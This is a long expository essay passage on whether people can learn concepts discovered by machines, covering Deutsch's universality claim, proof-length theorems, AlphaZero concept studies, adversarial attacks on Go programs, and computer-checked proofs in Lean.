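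Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a fully human intellect if someone could make the necessary intricate changes to its neurons. If so, a brain can have suitable hardware and still never understand quantum theory, so the hardware half of the argument is not enough by itself. The conclusion then depends on whether human software can reach every explanation.

Deutsch supports this view by comparing human thought with evolution. Evolution has to improve a design by small steps, each of which must leave a living organism, so it will never produce a system for deflecting asteroids. An aeronautical engineer can imagine a different tailplane and find its faults without building any of the intermediate aircraft. "We can get to any idea," Deutsch told Naval. The comparison shows that human thought ranges much more widely than evolution does, but Chomsky's reply still applies, because an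 infinite range of ideas can still exclude some.

### The cost of doing it by hand

Suppose a machine reaches a conclusion in 10¹⁵ elementary operations. A person performing one operation a second, without sleep, would need about 32 million years to repeat the work, and one slip in every million steps would produce a billion errors. Deutsch would tell this person to use a computer, but he accepts that some problems are too large even for a computer. He gave Patel the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. For many such lists, people could not find the answer within the age of the universe.

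A difference like this may be more than one of degree. Aaronson argues that in his field, which studies the time and memory that computations need, the gaps are often so large that one has to treat them as differences of kind. He compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book. He means the gap between methods whose time or memory use grows as a power of the problem's size n, such as n², and methods whose use grows exponentially, such as 2ⁿ.

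| Size of problem (n) | n² steps, by hand | 2ⁿ steps, by hand | 2ⁿ steps, at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | under 2 minutes | 17 minutes | a microsecond |
| 50 | 42 minutes | 36 million years | 13 days |
| 100 | 2.8 hours | 4 × 10²² years | 40 trillion years |

Aaronson's distinction only partly matches the one between people and machines. In the same amount of time, a machine that is 10¹⁵ times as fast as a person at every problem size can handle problems only about 50 units larger with a method that takes 2ⁿ steps, but more than 30 million times larger with one that takes n² steps. So greater speed lets a machine handle much larger problems than a person can when an efficient method exists, but only slightly larger ones otherwise.

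His account of knowledge is more directly relevant to concepts. He suggests that much of what people mean by "knowing" is having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. Knowing Spanish is an example. Someone can know that 43 × 37 is 1591 without knowing the prime factors of 1591, because multiplying is easy and factoring is hard. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. "The first prime larger than that" also describes exactly one number, and a program could eventually find it, but nobody would say that mathematicians knew it.

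By this standard, a person who has the machine's rules but would need 32 million years to apply them does not have the machine's concept. A concept is supposed to let whoever has it recognise and predict things, which no one can do with a concept that takes longer than a lifetime to apply.

### Computing without understanding

A further difficulty is that a person can carry out the steps of a program without understanding what they are about, and extra time would not change that. The American philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the shapes against his rules and passes back answers that a Chinese reader finds sensible, but he has no idea what the conversation is about. Searle meant this as an argument about whether programs can understand. The narrower point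 against Deutsch is that the man carrying out the steps does not understand Chinese, even if the program, or the room as a whole, does.

Several contributors make this point in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*. One discusses Einstein's remark, quoted by Deutsch, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." The contributor argues that when Einstein wrote something down, the important results went back into his head and he could reason further with them, whereas a person simulating a giant brain on paper would not absorb its results in this way. The same contributor says that in kindergarten he could have learned the symbol manipulations behind any computation, but he would not have known why he was doing them or been able to work out one he had forgotten.

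Another contributor mentions the Ackermann function, which has a short definition but grows extremely fast. In its usual form, its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. He says that with an endless notebook he could calculate the value for 5 and 5, but would understand it no better afterward. He also notes that people understand plenty of things they have never computed.

Deutsch himself separates computing from understanding. In his book he describes a network of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. An observer could trace every collision and correctly predict that a particular domino will never fall, without learning that it stays up because the number is prime. He also told Naval that the mathematician David Hilbert heard Einstein lecture and then wrote down Einstein's equations of gravity without understanding them.

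So Deutsch must mean that a person could learn to understand a machine's reasoning, not just simulate it by hand, much as Searle's man could leave the room and take Chinese lessons. The example he gave Patel was his colleague Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but not enough to do the work of learning it. Nothing about Hall's brain prevents him from learning it. But we know the lessons would work because other people already speak Mandarin. We don't know that people could learn a concept that exists only in a machine, and the universality of computers doesn't show that they could.

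Deutsch told Patel that if understanding something depended on a special part of the brain, engineers could build a device that sent the same signals and connect it to people who lacked that part. Perhaps a brain enlarged in this way could grasp any concept that a machine could. But the contributor who gave the kindergarten example observes that his enlarged future self might be unable to explain the concept to his present self. Whether people can learn such a concept depends on whether the added piece of brain counts as a tool or as a change to the mind itself. If it changes the mind, Deutsch comes close to McGinn's position, since both would accept that the concept is out of reach for minds built as ours are now.

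### Where universality begins

Anyone who thinks that people are universal explainers should be able to say at what level of ability universality begins, and why it begins at that level. Patel raised this problem with Deutsch, citing an American survey of adult literacy in which 21 to 24 per cent of those tested were at the lowest level. Patel said that people at that level cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that severe brain damage can prevent people from doing such things, but that it does not affect a quarter of the population. He said that these people lack the background and perhaps the desire, and could acquire both. He gave the example of his own relatives, who were forced to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never meant to speak.

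The reply may be right about literacy, but it doesn't establish where the threshold for being a universal explainer lies. If some people fall below it, there might be another threshold above everyone. If it lies exactly between apes and people, there should be a reason for that besides the fact that people are setting it.

Patel also suggested that creativity comes in degrees. A cat that wants to open a door may climb onto a worktop and jump on the handle, although it has never seen another cat do so. This looks like guessing and testing, and if cats have limited creativity, people may have creativity with wider limits. Deutsch answered that inherited programs can produce very sophisticated behaviour in surroundings an animal has never met, and that the same program would lead the next animal to do the same thing in the same circumstances. He considers telling a story or forming an explanation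 a different kind of activity. If he is right, there is no scale of creativity that runs from cats through people to more creative minds. But his distinction only separates people from cats, and it leaves open whether human creativity has limits.

Sharp thresholds exist in computing. A Turing machine that can read its tape but not write on it cannot check whether the brackets match in arbitrarily long expressions. A machine that can also write is universal if it has a suitable table of rules. We can say exactly what the extra ability is and prove what it makes possible, so the threshold is not arbitrary. Deutsch has no comparable account of explanation, and he admits that people understand little about how creativity works.

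### Notebooks, chunks and notation

Deutsch's defenders can reasonably reply that the 32-million-year calculation assumes a person would have to repeat the machine's steps, and that people rarely learn anything that way.

Part of the reply is that external memory lets people get around the limit of about seven items that Miller found. Another part is chunking, in which a learner learns to treat several items as one. The digits 149217761945 are hard to hold in mind until someone notices that they are the years 1492, 1776 and 1945. Chunks can be combined into larger chunks, so a mind that handles only a few items at once can still work with very complex structures.

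Better notation and better concepts can save even more. Suppose the machine's 10¹⁵ operations consisted of adding up all the whole numbers from 1 to 10¹⁵. Done one at a time by hand, this takes 32 million years. But the first and last numbers add up to 10¹⁵ + 1, and so do the second and the second-last, and so on through all the pairs. The total is therefore

10¹⁵ × (10¹⁵ + 1) ÷ 2 = 500,000,000,000,000,500,000,000,000,000,

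which takes a minute or two, and the person who works it out this way understands why the answer is right.

Aaronson gives an example in which the machine lacks a concept that people have. Anyone who can count sees immediately that if 1,001 pigeons go into 1,000 holes, at least two must share. But a standard solving program, given the same problem as a logical formula, tries one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. Researchers have proved that large classes of such programs cannot do better.

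These examples show that the length of a calculation is a poor guide to how hard its result is to understand, but not that every long calculation has a short substitute. Deutsch's view requires something like that, because a person can understand an explanation only if it breaks into pieces that she can hold in mind and work through in a lifetime. Explanations in general are too loosely defined for anyone to prove much about them, but mathematical proofs are defined precisely enough to allow it.

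### Short truths with very long proofs

A formal theory consists of axioms, which are statements assumed without proof, and fixed rules for deriving further statements. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by one of the rules, so a program can check it. The standard theory of the whole numbers is Peano arithmetic.

Some short theorems have only very long proofs. In any consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can recognise, no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs* (2012) explains why in a sentence.

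1. Suppose there were such a function *f*, so that every theorem of *n* symbols had a proof of at most *f*(*n*) symbols.
2. A program could then take any sentence of *n* symbols, calculate *f*(*n*), list every string of symbols up to that length, and check whether any of them is a proof of the sentence.
3. If one is, the sentence is a theorem. If none is, the sentence has no proof at all, because *f*(*n*) symbols would have been enough.
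4. The program could therefore settle, for every sentence, whether it is a theorem. Church and Turing's work implies that no program can do this.
5. So there is no such function.

Some theorems n symbols long need proofs of more than 2ⁿ symbols, and the same is true for any faster-growing computable function in place of 2ⁿ. *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers* (2020) proves this for the theorems of pure logic, which need no axioms about numbers. There is still a bound on the length of the shortest proofs for theorems of any given length, because there are only finitely many such theorems. Lacerda (2014), in *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver*, derives a bound from the Busy Beaver function, the greatest number of steps that a program of a given size can run before it halts. No program can compute that function, so the bound can't be used to decide when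 to stop searching for a proof.

This result doesn't show how short the troublesome theorems are. The logician Kurt Gödel's 1936 speed-up theorem is more useful for that, as the following statement illustrates.

*This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.*

Gödel had shown how to write statements that refer to themselves in the language of arithmetic. One such statement is "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If it had a proof that short, it would be false, and Peano arithmetic could confirm that by checking the proof line by line. Peano arithmetic would then prove both the statement and its denial, and so would be inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then, the statement has no such proof, so it is true. It is also provable, by listing all the strings of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and checking that none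 is a proof of it. But every proof has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A person who read one symbol a second for 80 years would read 2.5 billion.

The statement fits on one line, but no human life is long enough to read any of its proofs in Peano arithmetic. The paragraph above could still show that it is true because it assumed that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel proved that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but a stronger theory that includes this assumption has a short proof of the statement. This is the speed-up, and in one way it favours Deutsch, since adding a single principle of reasoning replaces a proof that nobody could ever write out. But the stronger theory has its own statement of the same form with enormous proofs, and so does each further theory built in the same way. Whichever of these theories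 people work in, it will have some short truths whose proofs are all too long to read in a lifetime.

A less artificial example than Gödel's is the statement that no proof of at most *m* symbols leads to a contradiction. The length of this statement is roughly proportional to the number of digits in *m*. According to *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026), the length of its shortest proof within the theory grows at least as fast as some fixed power of *m*, so each extra digit in *m* multiplies the minimum length of the proof.

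Even very simple theories have the problem. Presburger arithmetic deals with addition but not multiplication, and a program can decide whether any statement in it is true. But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that some true statements of length *n* have no proof shorter than about 2 to the power 2ᶜⁿ, where *c* is a constant. If *c* were one tenth, a statement of 100 symbols could need a proof whose length is a 309-digit number. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2024), the philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo quote Rabin's conclusion that this will happen "very often, perhaps even almost always" with rather short sentences, though the theorem guarantees it only for some.

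### Why machines meet the same limit

These theorems apply to machines as well as people. Neither a machine nor a person could write out a proof with more symbols than the universe has atoms, and no increase in speed lets a program decide an undecidable problem. Dean and Naibo build on this to argue that finding proofs is inherently difficult for any computing system. They reason that finding proofs is a central aim of mathematics and that it is extremely hard as measured by the theory of computation. They argue that problems this hard are intractable in general on any hardware people could build and use.

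A network of processors could in theory avoid exponential search time if each processor could keep creating new ones without limit, because each candidate proof could then have its own processor and all of them could be tried at once. Such a network is physically impossible. The chips that run neural networks do many operations in parallel, but the number is fixed by the chip's design. If a search takes 2ⁿ steps, a billion machines working together can only handle values of n about 30 higher than one machine can in the same time.

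The theorems concern a theory's statements in general, but mathematicians care about particular ones. Dean and Naibo treat this as a serious objection, because the questions people choose to study may be easier than the worst cases. As of 2024, they knew of no famous open question whose solution could be credited to a computer. A computer could still settle one without contradicting any of the theorems.

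In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses, Gödel asked the more practical question of how quickly a machine could find out whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. Trying every string takes about 2ⁿ steps, which is infeasible even when *n* is 1,000. Gödel wrote that if some method needed only about *n*² steps, machines could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. A general version of his question is now called the P versus NP problem. Nearly all specialists expect that no efficient method exists, which would mean that machines, like people, have no general shortcut to proofs.

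Machines have an advantage between the two extremes. A proof of 10¹² symbols fits on an ordinary disk, and a computer can check every line, while a person reading one symbol a second would need more than 30,000 years. Such a proof might have a short equivalent that depends on an idea nobody has thought of yet, much as a short formula replaces adding the first 10¹⁵ whole numbers one by one. Nobody knows an efficient way to tell whether one exists, so a person faced with the long proof may be unable to find out whether it contains a concept to learn.

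## What game-playing programs discovered and what people learned from them

A machine's new idea is easier to recognize in a board game than in a very long proof. The rules fit on a page, so anyone can list what a program started with. Centuries of recorded games show what people already knew, and a set of puzzles can measure what they have learned since.

The best-documented case is AlphaZero, a program the company DeepMind introduced in 2017. Samuel had given his checkers program a list of factors to weigh, which left open whether a machine could come up with its own. AlphaZero was given no such list and no human games.

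### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. The network is a very large formula whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Given a position, it produces a probability for each possible move and a value *v*, its estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The adjustable numbers start out random, so the network's first estimates are useless, but they improve as the program repeats a training cycle.

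1. From the current position, the search follows a line of moves. At each position *s* along the way, it takes the move *a* with the highest value of

   Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) ÷ (1 + N(s, a)).

2. When the line reaches a position that the search has not met before, the network supplies move probabilities and a value for it.
3. The search adds this value to the running average of every move that led there, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.
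4. After several hundred such lines, the program plays a move, favouring the ones that the search tried most often.
5. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result *z*, which is 1, 0 or −1.
6. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the proportions in which the search tried each move, and its value moves closer to the result.
7. The adjusted network guides the next games, and the cycle begins again.

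In the formula, Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through the move. P(s, a) is the probability that the network gave the move before the search tried it. N(s) counts how often the search has passed through the position, and N(s, a) counts how often it took this move from there. The second half of the formula is therefore larger for moves with a high P(s, a), and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often. The constant c sets how much weight this half has relative to Q(s, a).

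Suppose c is 1.25 and the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried a natural capture 80 times, with P = 0.6 and Q = 0.10, and an odd-looking retreat three times, with P = 0.05 and Q = 0.30. The capture scores 0.10 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 10 ÷ 81, or about 0.19. The retreat scores 0.30 + 1.25 × 0.05 × 10 ÷ 4, or about 0.46, so the search tries the retreat next. If the retreat keeps its good average, it will get most of the later visits, even though the network initially gave it a low probability.

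The training step then passes this discovery to the network. If π(a) is the proportion of visits that went to move *a*, and p(a) is the network's probability for it, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

together with a small penalty on large weights. The next version of the network will give more probability at first sight to retreats of this kind. What took the old network hundreds of steps of looking ahead, the new one partly recognises at a glance, and its own searches start from there. This is how processing power can turn into something like a concept.

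The rules determine the legal moves, the position each move leads to, and the result at the end of the game. DeepMind's engineers designed the network, the search formula and the training method. The program learned which positions are good entirely through computation.

Most of AlphaZero's processing power went into training. DeepMind used about 5,000 specialised chips to generate practice games, including 44 million games of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that during play AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero beat Stockfish despite examining far fewer positions. The difference in total computation was smaller, because AlphaZero's large network needed far more arithmetic than Stockfish to judge each position.

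Search during play still contributes a great deal. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues at DeepMind tested an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, with and without search. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, the full program reached 5,185 and the network alone reached 3,055, a gap so wide that the network alone would almost never beat the full program. Much of the program's advantage over people in Go therefore came from doing more calculation, on top of whatever the network had learned.

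### The human concepts AlphaZero rediscovered

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) examined whether a program that had never seen a human game understood chess in a wholly alien way. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, was one of the co-authors.

The network processes a position in layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. For each human concept, such as having two bishops or being able to take the opponent's queen, the researchers looked for a weighted sum of a layer's numbers that predicted whether, or how strongly, the concept applied. They fitted most of these sums, called linear probes, on about 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. If a probe works, the layer contains the information in an easily readable form. They ran the same test on the raw board and on an untrained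 network to check that the information came from training.

The network learned many human chess concepts. It learned the value of the pieces early, and its values were close to those in beginners' books, where a queen is worth nine pawns and a rook five. King safety and piece mobility became important in its evaluations later. Before seeing the other results, Kramnik compared games between versions of the program from different stages of training and described much the same order.

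This is evidence that minds with different makeups can develop the same concepts. Language models also contain readable human concepts, but they learn from human writing. AlphaZero and human players shared only the rules of chess and the aim of winning, which were enough to lead both to many of the same ideas. The rules make some facts true for every player, such as that a queen controls more squares than a rook.

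The agreement was incomplete. As AlphaZero became stronger, Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to read from AlphaZero's network. For most concepts, probe accuracy stopped rising about halfway through the layers, so the later layers were either choosing moves or computing something not on the researchers' list. When the researchers searched those layers without a list, they could not explain most of the patterns they found. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it.

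AlphaZero's opening play also developed differently from that of humans. Human players began with an overwhelming preference for advancing the king's pawn two squares, and over the centuries added other first moves. AlphaZero began by giving all 20 possible first moves equal probability and narrowed them down. Its preferences also varied between training runs. In one position from the Ruy Lopez opening, experts consider two replies about equally good. Of four separately trained versions of AlphaZero, two gave one reply about 90 per cent of the probability, and the other two gave nearly as much to the other. So some of what looks like a machine's special insight may be an accident of one training run.

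### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues could find only concepts they already knew to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked but could learn. They released the work as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), and published it as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

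The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal space. In one late layer, the network represents a position by a list *z* of 16,384 numbers. A concept is another list *v* of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives v · z, which measures how strongly the concept is present in the position.

To find such lists without naming any concept in advance, the researchers used the record of AlphaZero's searches. Each search contains the line of play that the program preferred and inferior lines that it rejected. If some concept explains the preference, it should be more strongly present along the chosen line. For every step *t*, the researchers therefore required that

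v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t),

where z⁺ comes from the chosen line and z⁻ from a rejected one. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Among the non-zero lists that satisfy all these conditions, they looked for the one with the smallest total size, which usually leaves most entries at zero. To favour advanced ideas, they started from positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero, one slightly better than the other, preferred different moves.

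Most of the results were useless because they applied to a single position or did not help anyone play better. The researchers removed these by testing whether each concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in less than a fifth of the concept's example positions, trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. If the concept was real, this student should improve more than it would after the same training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

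The other filter was for novelty. The researchers put grandmaster games and AlphaZero's own games through the same network and extracted the typical patterns of activity from each set. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than the patterns from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates after both filters. Novelty here means that an idea rarely shows up in human play, so a grandmaster may still have thought of it and rejected it.

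Four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles, then worked through puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Each was given three or four concepts that the others did not get. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept unaided. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, with no explanation in words and no labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. Finally they tried four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

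| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved. Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, where it helps to control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5, where it provokes a black pawn to advance and attack it. The bishop then retreats to e3 anyway, but the pawn's advance has weakened the shelter of Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still at home. Chess players have always provoked weaknesses and occasionally sacrificed queens, but combining the two for a slow advantage was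 new. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and the evidence is weak. Only four grandmasters took part, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and the grandmasters may have learned merely to look for strange moves. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have tested this last possibility. The researchers made that comparison for the student program but describe none for the grandmasters. They also probably understate the uncertainty in their results. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but if scores rose for eight concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two, the usual calculation over the 13 concepts cannot give a standard error below about 0.3.

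It is also hard to say what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common, and they describe the concepts only tentatively. A grandmaster who solves more of the puzzles may have acquired the concept without being able to state it, just as native speakers follow grammar rules they could not write down. Such a grandmaster would have the concept but would not be able to explain it to students.

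The experiment gives some support to the claim that machines find new concepts that people can learn. It could hardly have supported the stronger claim that machines find concepts people cannot learn, because the researchers selected concepts for being teachable. Many candidates were rejected because a student network with the same architecture as its teacher failed to learn them. Differences between human and machine minds cannot explain those failures, so the rejections do not suggest that the ideas are beyond human reach. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network. If AlphaZero has others that depend on more complicated combinations, nobody has yet tried to teach them in this way.

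### Move 37 and human Go after 2016

Schut and colleagues' best-known example of knowledge unique to a machine comes from Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Players had learned to avoid such moves early in the game because they let the opponent take secure territory along the side in return for vaguer influence in the centre. Commentators at first wondered whether the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the match 4–1.

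Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts. Cade Metz reported in *Wired* that AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. This is an extreme version of the worked example above. The program started with a very low probability for the move but chose it because it rated the positions that followed highly.

However, a low probability is a poor sign that an idea is beyond people. In the fourth game, Lee's 78th move split AlphaGo's position and led to his only win. Metz reported that AlphaGo had also given that move about one chance in 10,000. Soon after AlphaGo played move 37, experts could explain how the stone worked with others across the board, and professionals began to make similar moves.

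One dramatic move is little evidence of how much human players learned overall. Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and Griffiths measured this in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They collected more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each one, they used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. They judged a decision to be better when the difference between the two estimates was smaller.

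Human players made markedly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also made more novel moves, ones that nobody on record had made in the same situation, and after 2016 these moves were more closely associated with good decisions than before. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to abandon traditional habits and explore.

Because a program graded the moves, a player who memorised its favourite openings would score well without understanding them. But a Go opponent can leave the memorised line at any point, and the player must then know why the program's moves were good. The study also compares periods, so other changes in training could account for part of the improvement. Still, it covers a whole profession over several years, so it usefully complements the experiment with four grandmasters. Neither study found that people had reached the limit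 of what they could learn.

### How amateurs beat superhuman programs

In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the strongest Go programs had a serious weakness. They trained a new program solely to beat KataGo, a free program that learns by a method based on AlphaZero's. The new program practised by playing millions of games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that searched deeply enough to be superhuman, though the new program played so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

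The attack relies on the rule that a player captures a group of connected stones by filling the last empty point touching it. The attacker builds a small group in KataGo's territory and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the attacker then slowly surrounds from outside. KataGo's network continues to rate the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and KataGo loses a large part of the board at once. A human player of modest strength would see the danger many moves earlier.

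People could copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, studied it and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without a computer's help during play. The same method worked against other leading Go programs. More search helped KataGo, but even with ten million steps per move, it lost most of its games to the attacking program.

The likely reason is that a network trained by self-play improves in the kinds of position that its own games produce. If neither side ever surrounds a ring in this way, training never corrects the network for misjudging one. Its concept of a safe group can then match the rules in millions of ordinary positions and still be wrong about an unusual shape. The human concept is better in this respect, because a beginner who has learned the rule of capture by counting empty points can apply it to a ring as easily as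 to any other group.

Later work fixed particular weaknesses but not the general problem. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They examined a version of KataGo that had trained on hand-made examples of the attack, trained another over repeated rounds against an attacker that looked for its weaknesses, and built a program around a different type of network, in case the original type caused the weakness. Some of these programs resisted the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat each of them in roughly three-quarters to nine-tenths of games, mostly with new variations on the ring. The defences did make attacks harder to find and carry out. A better defence may yet succeed, since the study tested only three.

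The attack is another case of people learning a new idea from a machine. A computer search found it after human players had failed to in several years of games against superhuman programs. People then understood it well enough to use it themselves.

### Whether there is a single scale to exceed

A program can be far better than any human at Go and still lose to an amateur in a way that no professional would. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that this seems contradictory only because people picture intelligence as a ladder, with animals below humans and superintelligence above.

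Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are a great many of both, and no principled way to decide how much each should count. Suppose a person scores 5 on each of two tasks, while a program scores 9 on the first and 2 on the second. If the tasks count equally, the program is ahead, with an average of 5.5 against 5. If the second task counts twice as much, the program's average falls to about 4.3 and the person is ahead. They conclude that any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary.

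Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and say machine intelligence is likely to be "strange", combining superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes in the same field. Image classifiers, for example, mistake one object for another after changes to a picture that no human can see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that such mistakes don't prove that the programs understand nothing, as critics have claimed, because optical illusions fool people, who are still intelligent. By the same reasoning, the ring attack doesn't show that KataGo knows nothing about Go. KataGo's victories over professionals also wouldn't show that it can do anything besides play Go. AlphaZero used the same method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but a network trained on chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* points out.

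The comparison with illusions has a weakness, because the failures differ in how easily people and KataGo can recover from them, as well as in how strange they look to people. A person who knows about an illusion can correct for it by measuring the lines with a ruler, and a Go player who has lost one ring of stones will watch for the next. KataGo does not learn from a defeat during a match, and even after retraining it remained vulnerable to variations of the attack.

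Under Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument, a machine that did better than people at every task would still come out ahead, however anyone weighted the tasks. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers virtually all domains, comes close to this and needs no single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a machine is unlikely because they expect people to keep some advantages as long as human minds and machines have different architectures. The results from chess and Go cannot settle that prediction about future machines. McGrath and colleagues' findings suggest that different architectures can converge on the same concepts when they face the same task, so a strange intelligence could still share some concepts with people.

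## Machine-found proofs and human understanding

A chess program's moves can be good even if nobody knows why, but mathematicians have usually expected a proof to show why a theorem is true as well as establish that it is. In 1976, computers began to make it possible to do the second without the first. In November 2026, a mathematician and an AI system solved what many considered the most important open problem in mathematics, using a proof that no person had read in full.

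### The four-colour theorem and Tymoczko's question

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, mathematicians at the University of Illinois, proved it by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering the smallest of them. They showed that this map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that a map containing it could not be the smallest, because a four-colouring of some smaller map would extend to it. This took about 1,200 hours of computer time, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

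In 1979 the American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether people who accept a theorem proved with a computer know it in the way they know other theorems. He held that mathematicians find an ordinary proof convincing, can check it from beginning to end, and could in principle write it out in a formal language. Nobody could check Appel and Haken's proof in this way, so mathematicians who believed the theorem were relying on evidence that the computer and its program worked properly. Tymoczko concluded that this brought something like a laboratory experiment into mathematics.

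Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story about a Martian mathematician called Simon, who proves many theorems in the usual way and becomes famous. Then Simon begins to leave out steps, claiming the argument is too long to print but he has verified it himself. His colleagues can reconstruct some of these arguments but not others, and his reputation is so great that they accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, except that people had better evidence of the computer's reliability.

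Critics answered that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. Human proofs can also be too long for one person to check. The classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries, fills well over 10,000 journal pages, and mathematicians who use it trust their colleagues' work on most of those pages. But this reply makes a stronger case that computer proofs provide knowledge than that they provide understanding. Somebody wrote each page of the classification and could explain it, while for most of the cases the computer handled, the only explanation was that the program had checked them.

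### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant reduces how much people have to trust by checking mechanically that every step of a formal proof follows from fixed rules. In 2005 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier used one called Coq to check a complete proof of the four-colour theorem, including the part done by computer. Most of the results of 2026 depend on another, Lean, which began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for verifying software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

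In Lean, a proof is a kind of program. Here is a complete example:

`theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

The part before the sign `:=` is the statement that, for any two statements p and q, if "p and q" holds, then "q and p" holds. The part after the sign is the proof, which takes evidence *h* for "p and q" and returns the second part of that evidence followed by the first. A small piece of code called the kernel checks that the second part is evidence for q and the first is evidence for p, so that together they are evidence for "q and p". The kernel uses the same rules to check a proof of a million lines.

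Lean's kernel checks a proof in the same way whether a person, a language model or a random search produced it. Tymoczko's Martians had to trust Simon, who both found the arguments and vouched for them. With Lean, people can rely on the checker instead of trusting whoever found the proof. But three things can still go wrong.

Lean's kernel may contain a bug. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same mistake is unlikely to occur in all of them.

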